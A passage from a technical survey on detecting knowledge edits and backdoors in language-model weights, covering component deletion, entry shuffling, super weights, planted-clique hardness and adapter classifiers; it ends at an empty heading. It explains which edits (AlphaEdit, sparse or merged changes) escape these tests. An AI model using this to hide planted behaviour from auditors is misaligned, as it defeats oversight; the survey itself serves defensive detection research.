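Another test from Youssef and colleagues uses the model's behavior as well as its weights. It rests on the idea that an edited matrix should change more than an unedited one when someone deletes its strongest components. The procedure is:

1. Take 100 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text that have nothing to do with the edit.
2. Delete the top k components of the suspect matrix, for each k from 0 to 15.
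3. For each of these 16 versions, let the model continue every passage by five tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. Count how many different continuations each passage receives, and average the counts.

A count of 1 means that deleting components never changed the continuation, and the maximum is 16. In GPT-J, the average count was 1.37 with the unedited matrix and 2.46 with edited ones. In Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. Of the paper's tests that use neither the base model nor a list of suspected facts, only this one showed any difference between edited and unedited weights in Llama 3.

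Youssef and colleagues suggest that the artificial change makes edited weights more sensitive to deletion. The edit also mixes with the original weights, which may add to this sensitivity. In the two-by-two ROME example, the edited matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Deleting its stronger component leaves rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are far from the original rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). Deletion removes some of the original weights along with the edit and can leave part of the edit behind, so an edited model may pass through several different behaviors as k increases.

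The test is practical to run. Llama 3 8B has 32 down-projection matrices, so checking them all would mean using 481 versions of the model, including the intact one, to generate about 48,000 five-token continuations in total. The test also doesn't require knowing ROME's key statistics.

Its reliability is much less clear. Youssef and colleagues compare edited weights with the originals, but someone testing without the base model would have to know what count to expect from an unedited matrix in each layer. The unedited averages for GPT-J and Llama 3 are almost identical, which is encouraging, but they don't show how much the count varies among unedited matrices. Deletion may have a large effect in some unedited layers, possibly including layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, whose MLP block depends heavily on a single input direction. If deleting the top component of that layer's down-projection disrupts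 the model, the test would give a high count for an unedited matrix.

The difference in Llama 3 is also fairly small, about half a continuation per passage, and how useful it is for detection depends on how much the count varies between unedited matrices. Youssef and colleagues give no threshold, ROC curve or false-positive rate for this test either.

### How deep other edits lie

Deleting components can also undo an edit, and the number that must be deleted gives some idea of which components contain it. Youssef and colleagues deleted the top k components of matrices they knew to be edited and checked whether the model's next token after the editing prompt matched the original model's. In GPT2-XL, deleting one component restored the original token in 87% of cases. In GPT-J, deleting one restored it in 32% of cases and deleting two in 73%, as one would expect if the edit lies mostly in the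 first two components. In Llama 3, the figure rose gradually from 5% with one deletion to 61% with four and 80% with 15.

The table shows the best results for single edits made with several methods. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND each change several matrices, and for these the same number of components was deleted from every edited matrix.

| Method | Model | Components deleted | Original token restored |
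|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 11 | 95% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% |
| r-ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 63% |
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 1 | 74% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

MEND edits are apparently the easiest to remove, since deleting one component from each matrix left fewer than 1% of them working. MEMIT edits are harder to remove. In Mistral, 97% still worked after one deletion, and about half still worked after 15. This fits the expectation that MEMIT's spikes are weaker than ROME's.

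AlphaEdit is the worst case for a test based on top components. The best results for AlphaEdit came after deleting about 30% of the components in GPT2-XL and 53% in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection away from existing keys, but the direction of its spikes can't fully explain it. The spikes are presumably also weak, because a strong spike that avoided all the natural outliers would become a new outlier.

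The norm growth in Llama3-8B gives a rough estimate of how weak each AlphaEdit update is. If 10,000 updates double a matrix's norm, and they are equally strong and perpendicular to the original weights and to one another, each has about 1.7% of the original norm. The corresponding figure for ROME in GPT-J is 6.6%. In a Gaussian matrix of Llama 3's shape, a spike with 1.7% of the norm would produce an outlier only 8% past the edge, so in a trained matrix it would not stand out from the natural outliers. The 1.7% estimate would change if the updates partly reinforced or canceled one another.

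Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that an edit can work without the dominant components. Their method, REVIVE, was designed to protect the model's general abilities, not to hide edits. It removes from each update every part that involves the leading singular vectors of the weight matrix. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, MEMIT with REVIVE made the new answer more probable than the old one for 96% of the facts, compared with 62% for MEMIT alone.

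REVIVE may not make a single edit harder to find. The filtered spike is perpendicular to the leading components on both the input and output sides, so those components keep exactly their original strengths and directions, and the spike can mix only with the weaker part of the matrix. If the spike is still strong after filtering, it would appear as a separate component, with little of the natural outliers mixed in. This follows from the algebra, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how strong a single edit is after filtering.

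### Reversing an edit is not detecting one

A high reversal rate does not mean that a test can detect edits at the same rate. Youssef and colleagues knew which matrices to change and which prompts to check when they reversed edits, and they picked the best k by comparing the results with the original model. A tester with an unknown checkpoint has none of this information. Deleting components from an unedited matrix can also change the model's answers, so a changed answer does not prove that the previous one came from an edit.

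The same limitation applies to their experiments on recovering an edit's content. In one, they trained a simple classifier to identify which relation an edit concerned. With two possible relations, it was right 99% of the time for GPT2-XL and 92% for Llama 3. With 30 relations, accuracy fell to 65% and 27%, compared with under 4% for guessing. The classifier must output one of the relations, even for an unedited matrix.

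The classifier also depends on the base model through its preprocessing. Before training it, Youssef and colleagues reduced each matrix to 50 numbers using principal component analysis, which begins by subtracting the average training matrix. Because all the training matrices were edits of the same original, this subtraction removes the original weights and leaves only differences between updates. The classifier would probably not work on a model from another family without new training edits.

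The method for naming the planted answer has similar requirements. After training on 600 edited matrices, it named the answer for new ROME edits with 99% accuracy in the GPT models and over 97% in Llama 3. For AlphaEdit, its accuracy was below 3% in both models tested. This fits the reversal results, in that an edit's content is also hard to recover when the edit does not stand out in the matrix.

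### Separating several edits in the same matrix

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a method to remove harmful edits from matrices that contain many edits while keeping the useful ones, using only the edited model. The method starts from facts already identified as edited, so, like the reversal experiments, it comes after detection.

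One test was based on the hypothesis that each edit occupies only a small part of the dominant components. It keeps these components but attaches an adjustable gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the leading singular vectors. Training the gates shrinks the entries that matter for the selected facts. Because the original model is unavailable, the edited model with all its dominant components deleted serves as an approximate target.

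In one experiment, researchers inserted 100 facts with ROME and then tried to reverse 50 of them. The table shows how often the next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts, and the edited model's for the facts they wanted to keep.

| Model and method | Reversed facts: match with original | Kept facts: match with edited model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, all dominant components deleted | 95% | 21% |
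| GPT2-XL, gates | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, all dominant components deleted | 79% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, gates | 76% | 84% |

Before the deletion, the edited models had matched the originals on the reversed facts only 21% of the time in GPT2-XL and 28% in Llama 3. Much of the information needed to produce the planted answers therefore lies in the dominant components, even with 100 edits in the matrix. The evidence is weaker for AlphaEdit in Llama 3, where deleting the dominant components raised the match with the original from 26% to only 51%. This also suggests that AlphaEdit's changes lie partly outside those components.

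The results are less convincing as evidence that each edit is sparse. In Llama 3, a single component has 18,432 gates, one for each entry of its two singular vectors, which gives the training a lot of freedom. Jiang and colleagues also edited the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit, which does not assume sparsity. For the ROME edits in Llama 3, this reversed the same share of facts as the gates did and kept more of the other edits (91%). On a second dataset, ZsRE, the gates often kept more of the other edits.

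Their hypothesis also draws on earlier work on the update matrices. According to Jiang and colleagues, research on the AdaEdit method found that editing still works well when one keeps only an update's top singular vectors and the largest entries within them. An editor could therefore change far fewer weights than ROME does, concentrating the edit in a few rows and columns.

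## Sparse changes and the entry-shuffling test

A ROME edit changes nearly every entry of its matrix by a tiny amount. The AdaEdit results suggest that an editor could instead concentrate the change in a few rows and columns, or even in a few entries. A change to a single entry, row or column has rank one, so it is still a spike, but a test applied directly to the entries can detect it at strengths far too low to produce an outlier.

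### The best test depends on where the change is

A 4,096 by 14,336 Gaussian matrix has about 58.7 million entries. If their standard deviation is s, the largest exceeds 6.1s by chance in about 5% of such matrices, so a single altered entry stands out by its size at around 6s. Changing an entry by δ adds a spike of strength δ, which would have to exceed the critical strength, 88s, to move the top singular value.

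The table gives the strength that each kind of change needs, calculated for Gaussian matrices with a false-positive rate of 5% per matrix.

| Location of the change | Best simple statistic | Strength needed | Typical change per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | Largest entry | 6s | 6s |
| One column | Length of the longest column | 20s | 0.3s |
| One row | Length of the longest row | 27s | 0.2s |
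| Whole matrix | Top singular value | 88s | 0.01s |

When a change is spread evenly over a square block, the largest entry is a more sensitive statistic than the top singular value for blocks up to about 25 rows by 25 columns. In larger blocks, each entry changes too little to stand out, and the top singular value works better.

The threshold of 6s depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes the weights of its trained networks as roughly Laplacian in some cases and closer to a power law in others. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a matrix of this size with Laplace entries would have around 10,000 entries larger than 6.1s, and the largest would typically be near 13s. If the entries followed a distribution with a power-law tail,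 such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a few dozen would exceed even 88s.

Prakash and Martin therefore consider any cutoff on individual entries arbitrary, and instead use the singular values of a shuffled copy of the matrix.

### How the shuffling test works

Prakash and Martin use the test to look for overfitting, not editing. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix at random, across both rows and columns.
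2. Compute the eigenvalues (squared singular values) of the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to their bulk.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the fitted edge by more than the Tracy-Widom scale of random variation.

Each eigenvalue counted in the last step is a correlation trap. The open-source program WeightWatcher carries out the whole procedure from the weights alone.

Shuffling a trained matrix's entries destroys the correlations between them, which produce most of its natural outliers. If the entries have light tails, the spectrum of the shuffled matrix should follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, however much structure the original had. The test therefore avoids the main problem with looking for outliers in the original spectrum, where natural outliers can be mistaken for an edit.

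A very large entry survives because shuffling moves it without changing its size. If the matrix contains an entry of size a, some column of the shuffled matrix has length at least a, and the top singular value is at least the length of any column. An entry well above the edge, which is 184s in the example, must therefore leave a trap. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proves this condition and identifies it with the BBP transition. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the transition occurs at a smaller entry size. In Gaussian noise, an entry just over 88s already produces an outlier.

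Shuffling the entries erases the low-rank structure of a dense edit. In GPT-J, a ROME spike of strength 6.9 changes a typical entry by about 0.0008, or 6.5% of the entries' standard deviation. Before shuffling, these changes line up along one direction and would produce a clear outlier in Gaussian noise. After shuffling, they only add noise, raising the edge by about 0.2%.

Shuffling also breaks up a block of changed entries. Changing every entry of a 60 by 60 block by 2s creates a spike of strength 120s, which is large enough to produce an outlier. Shuffling scatters those 3,600 changes across the matrix, so the shuffled matrix has no trap.

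A nonzero average entry can cause a trap, as large entries can, because shuffling preserves both. Martin and Hinrichs point out that the average can drift during training, since nothing explicitly controls it, and that the drift may be harmless. A matrix with mean μ contains a spike of strength |μ|√(nm), whatever the order of its entries. A dense edit could therefore leave a trap if most of its entries had the same sign.

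For ROME, this is unlikely. The part of the spike that survives has strength θ multiplied by two cosines, one for the angle between the input direction and a vector of equal entries, and the other for the corresponding angle on the output side. In GPT-J, the input cosine is about 0.6, judging from the share of rows that Youssef and colleagues found pointing the same way. If the entries of the residual r are evenly split between positive and negative, the output cosine is typically about 1/64. A spike of strength 6.9 would then leave a component of strength 0.06, well below the critical strength of 1.2.

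The remaining possibility is that the edit contains a huge entry. The largest entry of a ROME update is θ times the product of the largest entries of its two unit vectors. For it to exceed the critical strength in GPT-J, that product would have to be at least 0.17, so both vectors would need much of their length in a single coordinate. In theory, the test should therefore miss ordinary ROME edits, but Prakash and Martin's experiments include no edited checkpoints that could confirm this.

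### Comparing the spectra before and after shuffling

Statisticians also use shuffling in parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many components of a dataset are real. They compute the singular values of the original data and of shuffled copies, and keep the components whose singular values are larger than the shuffled copies produce. For a weight matrix, this method would count the outliers in the original matrix and use the shuffled matrix only to find the edge.

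Parallel analysis can detect a dense edit. In Gaussian noise, the GPT-J spike would lie far beyond the edge of the shuffled spectrum. But the method also counts everything that training put into the matrix. Martin and Hinrichs plot the original and shuffled spectra of a well-trained layer. The shuffled spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, while the original has a long tail beyond it, all of which parallel analysis would report as structure.

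Neither method can therefore isolate a dense edit, because trap counting removes it along with the learned correlations, and parallel analysis keeps both without separating them. Parallel analysis does, however, estimate the edge better than a Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted to the original spectrum.

### Traps in models that nobody edited

Prakash and Martin studied traps in networks that grok, meaning that the networks fit their training data early but learn to handle new examples only much later. They kept training well past that point, until accuracy on new examples fell again while training accuracy stayed perfect or nearly perfect. They call this late overfitting anti-grokking.

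The main experiments used a small classifier trained for ten million steps on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The table shows the average number of traps. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps weights small.

| Network | Before grokking | During grokking | Late overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
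| Digit classifier, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit classifier with weight decay, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digit classifier with weight decay, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, average of 8 matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the modular addition model, accuracy on new examples fell from 97% to 68% as the traps appeared. An eight-layer GPT-2-style model trained on synthetic facts showed the same pattern. Repeating the shuffle changed the counts slightly, but the difference between the phases remained clear. The counts stayed at zero through the first two phases even when Prakash and Martin rescaled the weights, so larger weights overall do not alone explain the traps.

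Large entries can explain at least some of these traps. In the late phase, the first layer of the digit classifier had two weights of about −14.8 and 5.7. The layer is a 200 by 784 matrix, and its weights started with a standard deviation of about 0.165. If most of them kept roughly that spread, the edge would be near 7 and the critical strength near 3.3, so either large weight could produce a trap without any correlation between entries.

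These experiments suggest that a trap is unusual in a small network that generalizes well. But Prakash and Martin ran the same procedure on two large language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found many traps in both. They used the open weights that OpenAI released, not copies that someone altered afterward. A rule that treated any trap as a sign of editing would flag both checkpoints.

Two checkpoints are too few to estimate a false-positive rate per checkpoint, but enough to rule out the simplest version of the test. Prakash and Martin suggest that the traps may indicate harmful overfitting, although they describe this result as screening evidence and warn against using trap counts as safety scores. The traps could also come from the distribution of the weights. Martin (2026) notes in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* that a matrix whose entries follow a heavy-tailed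 power law does not obey the Marchenko-Pastur law. The shuffled matrix would then have large eigenvalues even without overfitting or editing.

Ordinary training choices can create traps too. Martin and Hinrichs induced one in a small network by reducing the batch size or raising the learning rate.

Prakash and Martin test whether a trap affects the model's output by replacing it with a random vector and measuring how much the output probabilities change on random inputs. In their small networks, larger changes went with larger changes in test accuracy. This check needs neither training data nor the base model, so it could help a tester decide which traps to investigate first. But a direction learned in training can affect the output as strongly as one that an editor added.

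### Localized singular vectors

A sparse change also affects the shape of the singular vectors. The participation ratio measures how many coordinates a unit vector v effectively uses:

PR = 1 / Σ vᵢ⁴.

The participation ratio of a vector equals 1 if the vector has a single nonzero coordinate and d if all d coordinates have the same size. For a random Gaussian direction, it is about d/3.

For a 4,096 by 14,336 Gaussian matrix, the left singular vectors have participation ratios near 1,365. Suppose someone adds 100 times the entries' standard deviation s to one entry, which creates a spike about 14% stronger than the critical strength. The overlap formula predicts that the outlier's left singular vector will have 29% of its squared length in the altered row. Its participation ratio will then be about 12, even though the outlier is only slightly beyond the edge.

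The participation ratio of the shuffled matrix's singular vectors can also help identify the cause of a trap. A large entry concentrates these vectors in a few coordinates, whereas a shift in the mean spreads them almost evenly over all coordinates, giving a participation ratio closer to d than to d/3.

Localization is less useful for detecting ROME edits, because neither vector of a ROME spike has to be concentrated in a few coordinates. Localization can also appear without an edit. In the overfitted digit classifier, the top singular vector of the first layer changed from noise into a localized image resembling a digit. When Prakash and Martin used localization to predict which traps were harmful, the signal was weak and varied between experiments. Language models can also have localized directions without overfitting, because their massive activations involve only a few coordinates.

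### Super weights

Some of the most important weights in language models are in the matrices that editors change. In 2024, Yu and colleagues described super weights, single weights whose removal can ruin a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five; in OLMo-7B, it went from 9.59 to 42,024.

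Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which down-projection weights produced the largest jumps in activation. The same nine positions appeared every time, spread across layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16.

Down-projections also hold a disproportionate share of the largest weights. They contained 80% of the ten largest weights in the whole model and 52% of the hundred largest. A test that flagged down-projections for unusually large entries would therefore probably flag natural ones. These figures rank the weights but do not give their size in standard deviations, so they do not show whether super weights are large enough to leave correlation traps.

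Size alone doesn't identify a super weight either. Subramanian and colleagues removed weights selected by magnitude from five other models and saw no measurable effect. A tester can set an extreme entry to zero and see whether the model breaks, but can't tell from the result whether someone planted the entry, because it may be a natural super weight if the model breaks or an ordinary large weight if nothing happens.

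Another of their experiments suggests that a useful sparse change need not involve the largest weights. They trained OLMo-1B on science questions while allowing only 4,096 weights to change. Accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing, when those were the largest weights, but rose to 64% when they were chosen at random from the down-projections. The experiment tested ordinary training on a task, not the insertion of a fact. If an edit makes small changes to scattered weights of ordinary size, neither the largest entry nor the trap count would reveal it.

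### Sparse spikes that are hard to find efficiently

A sparse spike can be too weak for all of these simple tests and still be detectable in principle. Suppose someone changes every entry in a hidden 60 by 60 block of a 4,096 by 14,336 Gaussian matrix by the same amount, with signs that form a rank-one pattern. The top singular value reveals the block only if the spike is stronger than 88s, which requires changing each entry by about 1.5s. Tests that look for the largest entry, row or column work only if the change is even larger.

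A tester with unlimited computing power could check every possible block and every rank-one pattern of signs. For the right choice, the signed sum of the entries, divided by 60, has a mean equal to the strength of the spike and a standard deviation of s. Noise alone produces a maximum of about 40s over all the choices, so a somewhat stronger spike is detectable, even though it changes each entry in the block by only about 0.7s. This search is impractical because there are about 10³⁰² blocks to check.

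Computer scientists study this gap through the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of n points in which each pair has a 50% chance of being connected. Planting a clique means choosing k of those points at random and connecting them all to one another. The task is to tell whether a graph contains a planted clique. In a graph of a million points, a clique of 50 is far larger than any that chance would produce, so an exhaustive search would detect it. But the known fast algorithms need a clique on the order of √n points, or 1,000 here.

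The √n barrier is closely related to the BBP transition. If a matrix represents the graph with +1 for each connected pair and −1 for each unconnected pair, the clique is a k by k block of ones. This block adds a spike of strength k to noise with standard deviation 1. The critical strength for such a symmetric matrix is √n, so a clique smaller than √n produces no outlier eigenvalue.

The planted clique conjecture, which is unproved, holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques much smaller than √n. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was known to succeed below this size as of November 2026. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms, including sum-of-squares methods, fail there. As the paper's title suggests, some cryptography builds on this kind of hardness.

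The conjecture matters for sparse spikes because researchers have tied other detection problems to it. In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet linked it to sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a strong direction with few nonzero entries in noisy data. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) recounts a similar result for *submatrix detection*, the search for a hidden block with a raised average. If the conjecture is true, no efficient test exists for some sparse spikes that an exhaustive search could detect.

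These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of a random matrix. They don't give an exact limit for a 60 by 60 block in a matrix of a given size, and a more sophisticated algorithm might do better than the top singular value in that case. They also assume that the tester has no idea where the block is.

A tester who suspects a particular subject may have a much easier task. If the editor started from a ROME update and kept only its largest entries, the affected columns correspond to the largest entries of C⁻¹k, which the tester can compute from the edited checkpoint. If the tester recovers the correct 60 columns and their signs this way, a test along that one input direction would detect a spike of about 21s in Gaussian noise, roughly half the strength required for the exhaustive search.

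## Classifiers trained on many clean and altered weight files

When testers can't derive the null distribution from theory, they can try to learn it from examples. They collect many clean and altered weight files, reduce each to a list of numbers such as its leading singular values, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Researchers have used this approach mainly to find backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input. None of the results below comes from a model edited with ROME.

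### Twenty numbers per adapter

People often share a LoRA fine-tune as an adapter, a small file that holds only the low-rank updates ΔW and not the weights they modify. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for the updates to each of four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
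- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσᵢ
- the entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

A rank-one update has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. A rank-16 update with equal singular values has a concentration of 1/16 and an entropy of about 2.77.

A logistic regression then converted a weighted sum of the resulting 20 numbers into a probability, using learned weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to train each classifier and choose its threshold, and 50 of each to test it. All three classifiers reached 100% accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA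 Adapters*, covered only Llama and reported 97%.

The test adapters that the paper calls unseen were new only as individual adapters, trained with different random seeds. Their backdoors used the same two triggers as the training set (the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The result therefore shows that the classifier detects new adapters with familiar kinds of backdoors. Even on clean adapters from familiar datasets, zero false alarms in 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

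Some of the signal comes from the backdoor itself. In Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues mapped the strongest output direction of one update to vocabulary tokens and looked for the planted reply, "HACKED", among the top 20. The reply's average rank was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, where 21 means it was not in the top 20. The classifier made no errors at any of these rates, so for the weakest attacks it probably relied on something less specific than the planted reply.

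### Backdoors or training recipes?

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) also separated backdoored adapters from clean ones, using a much simpler statistic. Lelle trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a model's instructions. For the backdoored adapters, Lelle added 15 to 24 malicious prompts to the training data, each beginning with a trigger phrase and labeled "benign". Each adapter had 196 update matrices. Lelle divided each matrix's Frobenius norm by the square root of its number of entries, then took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones.

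The gap was narrow, about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. Lelle also set the threshold at the highest clean value, which guaranteed no false positives among them.

The two studies differ on which features matter. In Lelle's main experiment, measures of spectral concentration did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was among the more informative features and the Frobenius norm was the weakest. The studies examined different models, tasks and layers, so both findings may be correct, but the findings give little support to the idea that backdoors share a common spectral signature.

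Lelle's clean and backdoored adapters had the same base model, task, rank and number of training steps, so the added examples must explain the separation, but the trigger in them may not be the cause. The added examples contradicted the labels the model was learning from the rest of the data, and harmless examples that were equally hard to fit might have increased the norms just as much. The clean group included no adapters trained on such harmless examples.

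Changing the training recipe also shifted the statistic much more than adding a backdoor did. The table shows the statistic's range, in units of 10⁻⁵, when Lelle varied only the adapter rank.

| Adapter rank | Clean | Backdoored | Flagged by the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | None |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | All the backdoored adapters |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | All adapters, clean and backdoored |

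A tester can correct for rank by reading it from the adapter's settings file, but other differences are harder to handle. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The AUC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three of each kind. Chance alone would separate them in the expected direction one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

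The norm statistic therefore seems to measure how far an adapter departs from others made in the same way. It could be useful to someone who can reproduce the training recipe, but much less useful for checking an adapter of unknown origin.

Lelle also includes down-projection matrices, which most adapter studies leave out. Replacing the outputs of the down-projections in four consecutive layers of a backdoored model with those of a clean model cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the gate matrices cut it to 10% at best. Yet poisoning increased the norm of the down-projection updates by just 1.9% on average, less than for the other MLP matrices. The replacement experiment used a single pair of adapters, but it suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much a behavior depends on it.

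### Testing on unfamiliar attacks

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on attacks that were absent from their training data. It used PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters from *PEFTGuard* (2024). PEFTGuard also introduced a neural network that classifies adapters from their raw weights. Z-PEFT instead computes 16 spectral statistics for each of three matrices per attention head in every layer: the query update, the value update and their sum. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 49,000 numbers per adapter, which again go into a logistic regression.

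Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.9986 on new adapters from configurations it had seen in training. The table compares its results when Pitzalis and colleagues included a configuration in training and when they held it out. AG News is a dataset of news articles to classify.

| Configuration | AUC, included in training | AUC, held out |
|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd attack on AG News | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| RIPPLE attack on AG News | 0.999 | 0.941 |
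| Syntactic attack on AG News | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Alpaca attack | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Adapters of rank 2048 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 1.000 | 0.263 |

Near-perfect results on familiar attacks don't guarantee good results on new ones. Separation on the Alpaca attack fell from perfect to not much better than chance, even though the training data still included another attack on the same dataset. The result for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training, was worse than chance, so the classifier usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Because AdaLoRA is a training method and not an attack, this is strong evidence that the features mix signs of a backdoor with signs of the training recipe.

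Training on several attacks improved detection of an unseen one. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained on one AG News attack and tested on another, the average AUC was 0.87 for Z-PEFT and 0.82 for *PEFTGuard*. When they trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth, the averages were 0.94 and 0.84, although they limited *PEFTGuard* to 24 hours of training.

They also tested the earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which computes only five features from one layer. Its average AUC on the held-out attacks was 0.47. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain this, because on three attacks it scored only 0.41 to 0.64 even when trained and tested on the same attack. The change of benchmark may have caused the failure, since PADBench contains different models and only query and value updates. They did not include the 20-feature version in the comparison.

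Even Z-PEFT's tests are easier than real screening. The held-out tests vary the attack, the rank or the training method, but none tests a new dataset or base model on its own. Pitzalis and colleagues also set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real tester would not know.

### Merging removes the classifier's input

The more basic limitation for detecting edits is that adapter detectors compute their features from the weight change ΔW alone. An adapter file stores ΔW by itself, so the detector doesn't have to separate it from the base model's weights.

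Once someone merges the adapter into the model, the checkpoint contains only W + ΔW. Lelle notes that the update is then no longer recoverable, at least without the base weights. One can still compute the same statistics for the merged matrix, but they mostly describe W. If an update is perpendicular to W and has 1% of its norm, a backdoor that makes the update 3% larger would raise the norm of the merged matrix by only about 0.0003%. A strong update might still leave an outlier, depending on the critical strength for that matrix, but the training data for a classifier trained on adapters includes no examples of such outliers in a full weight matrix.

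### Classifying whole checkpoints

Some detectors do work on complete models. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, developed one for image classifiers that needs neither a reference model nor training examples. The final layer of such a classifier has one row of weights per class. A backdoor that sends every triggered image to one target class trains that class's row on features from images of all classes. If the features are never negative, as after the common ReLU function, the row's average weight should rise. The test sorts the row averages and computes

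Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

A high Q suggests a backdoor. Fields and colleagues tested Q on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoor detection. When the trigger was a small colored polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Backdoors triggered by a photo filter over the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but its table gives 16%.

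Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) did not find the signature in language models of code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* covers backdoored versions of nine pretrained models from the CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ families. The models classified code as safe or vulnerable, or decided whether two snippets were clones. Q always equals 1 when there are only two classes, so the researchers compared the weight distributions of the two classifier rows instead, and found no shift. They also found none when they froze everything except the final classifier, which forced the backdoor into the layer they were examining.

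Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights and that triggers in code require smaller changes. Another possible reason is that the features entering a transformer's final layer can usually be negative, so the argument for a higher row average doesn't hold. A ROME edit would not produce this signature, because it doesn't change the final layer.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained classifiers on the weights of many complete models to detect backdoors. Norms were of limited use. In one set of image classifiers, the average norm did no better than chance, and a classifier given the norm of every weight tensor reached 64% accuracy. Individual weights worked much better, so the team selected the 1,000 that best separated clean from backdoored models and fitted a logistic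 regression to them.

This method still depends on the base model. In most of the competitions, all the models with a given architecture were fine-tuned from the same reference model, whose weights Huster and colleagues subtracted. Even without subtraction, the classifier can learn a shared base from its training examples, because the base is constant across them. The relation classifier that Youssef and colleagues trained on ROME edits had the same advantage.

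The classifier sometimes did little better than guessing on models trained from scratch, with no shared base, until Huster and colleagues sorted the weights within each tensor by size. Sorting discards the weights' positions, so it would hide a dense ROME edit almost completely, as shuffling does.

The final TrojAI report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives results for a classifier based on general weight statistics, including norms and singular values. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 over seven rounds of the competition, with 0.95 for language-processing models and 0.75 for object detectors. Performance fell as models grew, which Reese and colleagues attribute partly to small changes being easier to hide in larger models. They add that larger models also produce more features, so the classifier needs more training examples. They conclude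 that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available, and much less well on large ones.

### What a classifier for edited MLP matrices would need

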